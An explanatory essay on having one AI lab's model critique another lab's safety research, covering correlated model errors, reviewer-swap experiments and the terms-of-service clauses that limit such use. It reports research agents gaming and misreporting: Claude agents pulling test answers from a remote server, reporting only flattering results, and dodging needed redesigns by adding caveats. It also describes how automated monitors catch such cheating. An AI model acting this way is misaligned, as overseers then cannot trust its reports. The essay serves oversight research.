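# Why AI labs rarely have rival models criticise their safety research, and how they could

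## What is cross-lab model critique, and what stands in its way?

Cross-lab model critique means using one AI lab's model to look for errors in another lab's safety research. The labs are leading AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their safety researchers study whether models deceive people, help with crimes or escape human control, and they test ways of training and monitoring models to prevent this. Like any research, this work contains mistakes. Authors and their colleagues miss some of them for the same reasons, and a reader with a different background will sometimes notice what they overlooked.

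Models now do part of this research and part of the checking. Each developer builds its models from related data with related training methods, and the resulting models form a family, such as Claude or GPT. If one Claude model helps run an experiment and another reviews the results, the two may share a weakness that a model from a different family might not have. Much of the value of cross-lab critique depends on how often other families lack the same weakness, which is an empirical question. Labs still rarely seek such critique, largely because of contracts, secrecy and competition.

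### Critique and testing

Cross-lab testing, in which one lab runs its own tests on another lab's model, has a different purpose from cross-lab critique. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what developers and users intend) on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. In the most labour-intensive part of that work, a Claude-based agent played the user in thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, nearly always with the tested model's name hidden. On most measures, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated users who asked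 for things like drug recipes or advice on planning an attack.

In that evaluation, Anthropic's researchers designed tests of OpenAI's models, Claude did much of the running and grading, and the result was a description of how those models behave. In a critique, the rival's model instead reads a piece of research and lists its possible faults. A critique can also reveal more to the rival. To test o3, Anthropic had to send its test scenarios to OpenAI's servers, but it was already working to release much of its test material to other developers. To get a critique of unpublished research, a lab would have to share the research itself.

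The reasons Bowman and colleagues give for their exercise also apply to critique. They write that much of the work on testing for misalignment stays inside the companies or comes out after long delays, which leaves room for blind spots, and that no single team can explore every useful test design. Their account also shows that even friendly access takes a lot of adjustment. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models because the filters would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic could not use any test that relies on a model's private reasoning text, and it left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because that model did not fit the interface Anthropic had built its tools for.

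### How much safety research models already do

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to have weak models supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which Claude agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, including deception, privacy violation and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users). An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it, tested the result and began again. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. But the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to test and revise, while Claude made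 more than 150 attempts in a single run, and Anthropic does not treat the two numbers as a direct comparison.

In the more striking trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of a more capable production model, Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic cautions that the failures it studied were narrow, that the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

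Anthropic learned that Claude agents could cheat, by pulling test answers from a remote server or by reporting only flattering results, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of their work. Opus 4.8 found attempts at cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, since attempts still tend to show in the agents' written reasoning, and it warns that the same may not be true of later models. However, one Claude model was checking other Claude agents, and the count leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. A model from another lab, given the same transcripts, would produce a second count to compare with the first.

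The agents also tended to propose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique. That may only mean that the technique is good, and human teams follow fashions too, but an outside reader is well placed to question such a choice.

These experiments show what models can do in safety research, but it is harder to establish how much they do day to day. Anthropic published broader figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it did large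 portions under close human direction, and it did not work with full autonomy in any of the measured areas. The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research, and safety is a small part of that. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research, and about 12% of the computing power that went to research driven by AI. Computing power is a rough guide, as some safety research needs more human thought than hardware.

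All of these are Anthropic's measurements of itself. It based the 26% figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. People also do little of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system sent roughly 100,000 transcripts a week to further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person.

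### Lab A, Lab B and an unpublished paper

Suppose a team at Lab A has written, but not yet published, a paper on a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers a question and estimates whether the answer is a lie. Lab A's own model helped write the paper, wrote code and ran some of the experiments. The team asked that same model to find faults, and it found a few small ones. Before Lab A relies on the detector, the team wants Lab B's model to try as hard as it can to find faults in the paper.

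A useful critic would need to see a good deal more than the paper:

- The text, to check whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether earlier work already contradicts them.
- The code. One misplaced line can let test examples slip into the training set, and the detector then looks far better than it is.
- The data. If the deceptive answers in it happen to run longer than the honest ones, the detector may have learned to measure length.
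- The transcripts of Lab A's model at work on the project. An agent that tried forty versions of an experiment and reported the best one leaves a trace here and nowhere in the finished paper.
- Details of the model under study: how Lab A trained it, on what, and perhaps recordings of its internal activity. Some quirk of that training could be the only reason that the detector works.

With the text alone, Lab B's model could do roughly what a journal referee does. Each further item would let it check more, but Lab A would have more to lose by sharing it. Anthropic, for example, invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to judge how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),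 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give others a roadmap and so add to the risks that worried METR.

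This worry does not always stop a lab from publishing. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text, even though this shows competitors where OpenAI stands, because the need for shared safety measures seemed more urgent. Both cases concern progress in making models more capable, which a paper on detecting deception would reveal less about. But the last two items on the list, transcripts of a model doing research and an account of how Lab A trained it, could contain the same sort of information that Anthropic blacked out.

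### Three routes to a second opinion

For Lab B's model to critique Lab A's research, the two must be in the same place. Lab A can send its research to the model, bring the model to the research, or move both to a third place.

Sending the research is the simplest of these. Lab A becomes a customer of Lab B and uses its API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's servers and get answers back. Bowman and colleagues reached OpenAI's models this way. However, Lab B's terms of service may include a no-compete clause, which forbids customers to use the model to build rival products or train rival models, and Lab A's lawyers would have to decide whether it covers safety research. Lab B can also refuse a competitor's account or close it later. Its safeguard classifiers, programs that screen requests and can block them or pass them to a weaker model, may mistake a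 file full of lies and manipulation for attempted misuse. Whatever Lab A sends will also stay on a competitor's servers for as long as Lab B's data retention rules allow.

If Lab B instead gives Lab A a copy of its model, Lab A's paper stays in-house, but Lab B takes on the risk. Lab A would hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could run the model, study it, alter it or pass it on. Lab B would be giving a competitor the product of its most expensive work. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data and programs sealed from the machine's owner while they run, might let Lab A run the model without being able to copy it, but Lab B would have to trust the hardware with its most valuable asset.

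Lab A can take this route without anyone's permission beyond a licence if it uses an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model privately, so Lab A could give it the code, data and transcripts without sending them outside the lab. Anthropic's deception experiment used an open-weight model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B, as the model that the agents tried to improve. But Lab A can choose only among the models that developers have released, and the best critic may not be one of them.

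The third place could be an outside evaluator such as METR, or a secure facility that neither lab controls. Lab A would deposit its research there, and Lab B would grant access to its model. Both labs would then have to trust the same third party with things they do not show each other. The evaluator would need their consent for everything it saw and published, as METR did when Anthropic held the right to redact. An agreement between rivals to exchange technical information can also draw the attention of competition regulators, even when its purpose is safety.

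Anthropic plans to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab, and says their access will be comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would put suitable people close to its safety research. Anthropic describes their job as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring measurements such as the 26%. Running another company's model over Anthropic's unpublished research would add to that job, and the other company would have to agree to it as well.

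## Does a critic from another lab catch what a lab's own model misses?

How much Lab A gains from asking Lab B's model depends on what share of the flaws missed by Lab A's own model are also missed by Lab B's. As an invented example, suppose a batch of Lab A's papers contains 100 flaws and Lab A's own model misses 30 of them.

- If a second critic also misses 30% of flaws, and its misses have nothing to do with those of Lab A's model, it will miss 30% of the remaining 30. That leaves 9.
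- If the second critic has many of the same weaknesses, it might miss 60% of what Lab A's model missed. That leaves 18.
- If Lab A simply runs its own model again, and it misses 90% of what it missed before, 27 remain.

The percentages are made up for illustration. Researchers have measured several similar quantities, though mostly on exam questions and short programs, which are easier to score than safety research.

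### Shared mistakes

The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. Pairs of more accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them.

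*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is weak evidence that their errors are related. The paper therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. The result is 0 for models with unrelated errors and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had more similar errors. This trend was only slightly linked to the difficulty of the questions, and the researchers have no full explanation for it.

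Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

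These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a second judge errs when the first does, which is what matters for critique. If two judges each err with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that probability is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, it is about 60%. On another 300 pairs, from a dataset about safety, accuracy fell to 71% and the same formula gives just over 70%.

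In this experiment, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as those of three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The errors of leading models and small open-weight models were almost uncorrelated (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false objections. Some of the correlation among the best models may also come from wrong official answers in the test, which would count against every good judge.

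Human forecasters are a useful baseline for how often models make the same mistakes, because surprising events lead people to make shared errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Some mistakes seem to be common to all models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5%, so choosing a different critic from among them would not have helped with those problems.

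### Leniency towards familiar text

A lab's model may also judge its own work too kindly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the most relevant test, which used questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from every model in the experiment, including its own, without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, after the analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

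Models also favour answers from other models in their family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had open-weight models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. Each model judged answers from another model in its family, but never its own. Qwen's answers were the best of the four, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would support them more than other answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support each family's answers got from a judge in that family with the support they got from the other judges. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

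Much of this bias seems to come from familiarity. Judges found each word of their own family's text about twice as predictable as other text, and controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. This makes the bias hard to remove by hiding names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models ranked medical answers, telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced their bias by only about 8%.

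A bias of a few percentage points is modest, and the order of the answers affected these judges more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped that order, the judges changed their choice 55% of the time.

### Experiments that swap the reviewer

All of this evidence is indirect. The direct test is to have models from one family and from another review work by the first. A few small experiments from 2026 do this.

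Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude, in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and one review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 85 (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96.

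In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without being able to run them, and handed in a final version. Claude's first drafts solved 106 problems and GPT-5.5's solved 83.

The counts from both experiments show how much the second reader missed of what the first pass had left:

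| Experiment | Left after the first pass | Second reader | Share it also missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 94 errors a Claude review missed | Claude again | 91% |
| Song | the same 94 errors | GPT-5.4 | 69% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 33 failed GPT-5.5 programs | GPT-5.5 again | 36% |
| Xiang and colleagues | the same 33 programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 10 failed Claude programs | Claude again | 70% |
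| Xiang and colleagues | the same 10 programs | GPT-5.5 | 70% |

Song's figures, 69% for the rival and 91% for the repeat, closely resemble the invented example, but they are less reliable than they look. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the texts that allow the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that chance could explain. The three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best round. The texts were in Korean, and a program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords. Since 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the best round were in English, the program may have undercounted the errors they found. Song, the sole author, acknowledges most of these problems.

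In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, whether review by the other model helped depended on which model was stronger. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures and broke 5 working programs. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failures, the same number Claude repaired itself, but broke 13 working programs, so its review made the final result worse. A critic that only lists faults could not break programs directly, but someone at Lab A would have to work out which objections were wrong. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

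The table also suggests that a lab should first get what it can from its own model. GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failed programs when it reread them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that had written insecure code recognised the weakness in 70 of 89 cases when asked to look for one, since checking is a different task from writing. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a second pass by the same model can work because it can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim at a time, or look up a source that the first attempt ignored. Song's 91% is for a Claude review that followed another Claude review with the same instructions, which is the case where a repeat adds least and a model from another family has the best chance of helping.

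Two other experiments had mixed results. In *RubricRefine* (2026), GPT-4.1 completed about 86% of a set of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its work and about 85% when it checked its own, which is no real difference, though the Claude version ran only three times. In *PROVE* (2026), which used medical images again, checks by another model separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-checks did for every model that answered. Checks by another model scored 0.82 and self-checks scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of that gap may come from GPT-5.4 being a strong checker, since it scored 0.80 on its own answers while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs.

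### Two families and one research question

None of these experiments used a research paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to notice when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and a budget for computing hardware to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

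The agents did the engineering almost unaided, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing setup. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked data and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence.

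A second Claude agent, which saw only the finished document, had reviewed the drafts. Over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, so in this case Claude did find serious faults in Claude's work. But the reviewer listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the writing agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which suggests that extra critics can do harm if the author can choose which one to believe.

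*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a similar gap between noticing a fault and acting on it. Claude 5.5 models passed between 45% and 78% of code changes that looked right but were wrong, and many of the reviews that passed a change had described the defect. A written list of faults that a person reads is therefore more useful to a safety team than a model's verdict.

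Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether their result depended on Claude or on the software they had built around it by giving the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. The model used up its credit in just over two days, ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset to work with, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

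The two model families failed in similar ways, which fits the idea that they share weaknesses in research judgement, but one question is very little evidence. Both systems also worked from nearly the same instructions and budget, which could have led them into the same mistakes. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own paper and never read Claude's, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have found faults that Claude's reviewer missed. Others could easily test this by giving both models the same flawed paper and comparing their objections with the experts', since Kirgis and colleagues have released the material for the personas question.

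### Shared training and rival bias

One objection to cross-lab critique is that a rival's model may miss the same problems, because the labs train their models on much the same public text with similar methods, and some open-weight models descend partly from the leading closed ones. The studies of shared errors support this. Safety research may be especially exposed, because every model has read the same literature. Anthropic's Claude agents nearly always chose the same technique against sycophancy, and a GPT model might well have chosen it too. Song also cites a finding that language models reviewing research papers focus more on technical validity than human experts do, and less on novelty. If models generally share that weakness, switching to another lab's model will not fix it.

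But the objection would be decisive only if the rival missed nearly everything that the lab's own model missed. For leading models, the estimated share is about 60% to 70% where the lab's own model is already strong. In the invented example, a rival that missed 70% would leave 21 flaws, compared with 27 if the lab ran its own model again. That is a smaller gain than the word "independent" suggests, and human reviewers would still have plenty to do.

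A rival's model might also be biased about the lab it reviews, for example through ignorance. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to the reviewers' own training, and most of these wrongly claimed that some feature or tool of Claude's did not exist. A critic that knows little about Lab A's internal software would probably make the same kind of mistake.

Commercial bias is harder to assess. In *AI providers have already used their control over access*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published a text by ChatGPT-6 claiming that several companies' models describe their own makers' controversies more favourably than similar ones at other companies. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible. If it exists, Lab B's model would tend to be too hard on Lab A. That is a safer error than saying too little, because Lab A can check an objection and discard it. A model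 might say too little because it missed the flaw or because its developer had limited its help with AI research.

Lab A can measure whether another lab's model catches what its own misses. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure each judge's accuracy and find which errors the judges share. A safety team could do the same by planting known flaws in papers it has already published, as Song did with his tutorials and programs, and counting what each model finds, misses and wrongly objects to. Because the papers are public, the team could send them to every other lab's model without revealing unpublished work.

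## What do the terms of service forbid?

Lab A would have to accept Lab B's terms of service even to test Lab B's model on published papers. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contain a no-compete clause. None of these clauses clearly stops Lab A from asking for criticism, but there is more doubt about what Lab A may do with the answer, especially if it leads Lab A to train its own models differently.

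### The clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one set of terms for businesses, which usually use the models through the API, and another for people who use the chatbots. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the API and took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the Claude app, so they would apply to a Lab A researcher who pasted the paper into a personal account.

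OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has the most detailed exceptions. A newer version replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and Lab A would have to check whether it keeps the exceptions. For Google's models, the relevant document is the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024). The 2025 version keeps the clause word for word.

| Terms | In force from | What the customer may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
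|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | use the services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | uses that Anthropic has expressly approved |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" | none |
| OpenAI, business | 31 May 2025 | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | classifiers that the customer keeps to itself; customised versions of OpenAI's own models |
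| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | none |
| Google, Gemini API | 14 May 2024 | use the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" | none |

Anthropic's business clause is the broadest of the three because it extends to any competing product. If Lab A used Claude to write the menus and buttons of its own chatbot, Anthropic's wording would seem to forbid it. OpenAI's clause would not apply to the same work done with GPT, because it covers only the development of models. In Anthropic's consumer terms, the more natural reading of the phrase about "any" machine-learning model is that it gives examples of competing products. Read literally, the phrase is broader than the business clause and would cover even a model that a student builds for homework.

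Two details in Anthropic's business terms make it harder for a customer to insist on a favourable reading. The exception for approved uses directly follows the words about reselling the service, so it could apply to the whole clause or only to resale. The terms also treat neither party as the drafter, which sets aside a common rule that courts read unclear wording against whoever wrote it.

None of these clauses has an exception for safety research. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of Grok) as of November 2025. They found that the terms often leave researchers unsure what the company meant, and that the differences between companies are perhaps the greatest difficulty. A lab that wanted critiques from four rivals would have to work through four contracts. Disputes would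 also be handled in different places, such as Texas for xAI and Hangzhou for DeepSeek.

Licences for open-weight models range from similar bans to no ban at all. Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, forbade using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama itself. Three months later, the licence for Llama 3.1 dropped this ban and instead required anyone who released a model trained on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed others to train models on its output. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models the same year under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause against competing use.

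### Four things Lab A might do

Lab A could use the rival's model in at least four ways, and the clauses apply to them differently. The judgements below are interpretations of the wording, and a lawyer for either lab could contest several of them.

| What Lab A does | Anthropic (business) | OpenAI (business, May 2025) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for criticism of the paper | seems allowed | seems allowed | seems allowed |
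| Changes a training method because of it | arguable | arguable | arguable |
| Trains an in-house critic on the answers | barred without approval | barred if the critic writes criticism, allowed if it only classifies | barred |
| Publishes a comparison of critics | seems allowed | seems allowed | seems allowed, except for some preview models |

**Asking for criticism.** Businesses pay for models to read documents and comment on them, and a list of objections to a paper is not a model. In the running example, however, Lab A's lie detector is a small machine-learning model, so if it repaired the detector after reading the criticism, Lab A would be using a rival's output to develop a model. OpenAI's exception covers this case fairly well, because it allows classifiers that the customer does not distribute or sell, and a lie detector classifies answers as lies or truths. If Lab A later sold the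 detector as part of its product, the exception would no longer apply, but Lab A could still argue that a lie detector doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells.

Suppose that Lab B's model reads a different Lab A paper, on a method for training models to be honest, and points out that the method mainly teaches models to lie in ways its detector misses. Lab A accepts the criticism, changes the method, and uses it to train its next commercial model. On a broad reading, the OpenAI clause forbids this, because Lab A has used a rival's output to develop a competing model.

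On a narrow reading, the clauses forbid only distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. OpenAI's exceptions support this reading because they cover building classifiers and customising OpenAI's models, and a customer would normally use the output as training data for both. The broad reading also has odd results, since an engineer at a rival lab would be in breach if she fixed a bug in the training software on GPT's advice.

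But "develop" is normally a wider word than "train", and companies that wanted to forbid only training on outputs could have written that. Anthropic's consumer terms use both words. Its business clause is about a customer's purpose in using the service, so Lab A's intentions would matter there. Lab A would have a better defence if it asked for the critique to check a safety claim than if it asked for help training its next model, though in practice it might want both.

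**Training an in-house critic.** Lab A might save a few thousand of Lab B's critiques and train its own model to write similar ones. This is distillation, and all three business clauses seem to forbid it. Lab A would have only a weak argument that a critic used solely by its own staff doesn't compete with anybody, because the critic would do a job Lab A had been paying Lab B to do. The argument would fail altogether if Lab A used the critiques to train the model it sells.

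OpenAI's exception would let Lab A train a classifier on GPT's answers, such as a program that labels papers "probably flawed" or "probably sound", and use it in-house. The exception would not cover a program that writes out objections, which are what a safety team needs. Lab A could instead train the critic on answers from an open-weight model whose licence permits it, but that model may be a weaker reviewer.

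Lab A might want to publish how many planted flaws each lab's model found, and the research on mixed reviewers depends on such comparisons. The no-compete clauses don't address this, but OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids either party from making public statements about its relationship with the other without written permission. A paper that names GPT as one of the critics is probably not such a statement, but a press release about Lab A's arrangement with OpenAI probably would be.

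Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* apply to unfinished products on Google Cloud and forbid customers from disclosing the output to a third party without Google's written permission. The terms exempt some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them through Google's enterprise platform. For any other preview model, Lab A could probably publish the number of flaws the model found but not its objections.

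### Safety research at a company that sells models

A university team that studies lie detectors sells no chatbot, so it can act on a model's criticism without building a competing product. Lab A sells a chatbot, and its safety research is supposed to change that chatbot. In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 developed alignment training for a commercial model. If a rival's model had suggested part of that training, the suggestion would have counted as both safety advice and help with a competing product.

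The legal risk therefore grows with the usefulness of the critique. If Lab A never acts on the objections, it has little to worry about but gains nothing. Separating the safety team from the product team would not help much, since the research has to reach the product to make it safer.

Lab A can remove the doubt by getting written permission. Anthropic's clause refers to uses that Anthropic has expressly approved, and both parties can sign an amendment. In OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form overrides the general terms wherever they conflict, so one sentence in the form could allow Lab A to act on criticism of its safety research. Lab B would then have to decide how much it wants to help a competitor.

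Hiring a consultant with a Lab B account is not a reliable way around the clause. Anthropic also forbids its customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competing product. OpenAI forbids its customers to resell or lease account access or to pass on API keys. A consultant who sold Lab A a finished review would be in a better position than one who passed on the model's answers, but would still need to check the terms against Lab A's plans.

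### Why the labs want these clauses

Anthropic objects that customers who train competing models on Claude's answers are using Anthropic's own infrastructure and investment against it. Training a leading model costs far more than copying some of its abilities through an API, so a lab that cannot stop the copying has less reason to invest. Anthropic also gives a safety reason. It tests Claude extensively before release, and a copy could keep much of Claude's ability without the same testing or safeguards.

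Both are good reasons to forbid distillation, but weaker reasons to forbid acting on criticism, because twenty objections to a paper transfer very little of a model's ability to the reader. The labs do have a practical reason to keep the wording broad. To Lab B, a customer that sends thousands of papers for review looks much like one collecting training data, and a broad clause means Lab B doesn't have to prove which it is.

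Critics answer that the terms are too broad. Davidson and colleagues write that researchers in borderline areas may have to reshape their ideas to fit the terms. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that the terms discourage good-faith research, restrain competition, and give companies something close to copyright in material that copyright law does not protect. Many writers and artists complain that the labs trained their models on other people's work without asking and now object when others train on theirs.

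### Would a court enforce them?

Henderson and Lemley doubt it, because a licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, and they think AI companies own very little of what these terms protect. American copyright law requires a human author, so most of what a model writes has no copyright. They argue that the weights probably have none either, because an automated process produces them. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign whatever rights they might have in the output to the customer, although Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. If Lab A trained a critic on GPT's answers, OpenAI would therefore have little basis for suing it for copyright infringement.

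OpenAI could still sue for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley think this might fail as well, because federal copyright law overrides state contract law where a contract tries to create what amounts to a private copyright. American courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the licence on a CD-ROM of phone listings. The buyer had put the listings online in breach of the licence, and the court enforced it even though the listings themselves probably had no copyright.
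- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims against a company that had collected public posts from X. One reason was that X's terms would have given it control over posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

Lab A would look more like the buyer in *ProCD*, because it would have opened an account, accepted the terms and paid for the service, whereas a stranger who finds a model's answers on the internet has agreed to nothing. OpenAI could also argue that its clause regulates how customers use a service rather than who may copy a text.

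Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to fare worse in court than clauses against harmful use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements apply California law to most customers outside Europe, and California is unusually hostile to contracts that keep people out of a trade. But its supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should ask whether a restraint between two businesses is reasonable, rather than strike it down automatically. A ban on copying a supplier's model might pass that test more easily than a ban on following the supplier's advice. Such clauses can also be challenged under competition law.

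Courts may rarely decide this, because both agreements send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private and sets no precedent for other customers. Lab A would also have mixed feelings about winning. If it sells models, it probably has a no-compete clause too, and a public ruling against Lab B's clause would weaken its own.

### Losing the account

Lab B can cut off Lab A's access without going to court. Anthropic's business terms let the company suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the no-compete clause, and it accepts no liability for any resulting losses. It must make reasonable efforts to send written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It can also end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice. So even if Lab A proved that the no-compete clause was void, it could still lose its account a month later.

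OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects customers somewhat better. It allows suspension when the customer actually "violates" the agreement, and OpenAI can end the contract early only if the customer goes out of business or fails to fix a serious breach within 30 days. But OpenAI can suspend without warning where that is reasonably necessary. A customer who disagrees has to try informal talks for up to 60 days before starting arbitration, and the paper it wanted criticised may be published by then.

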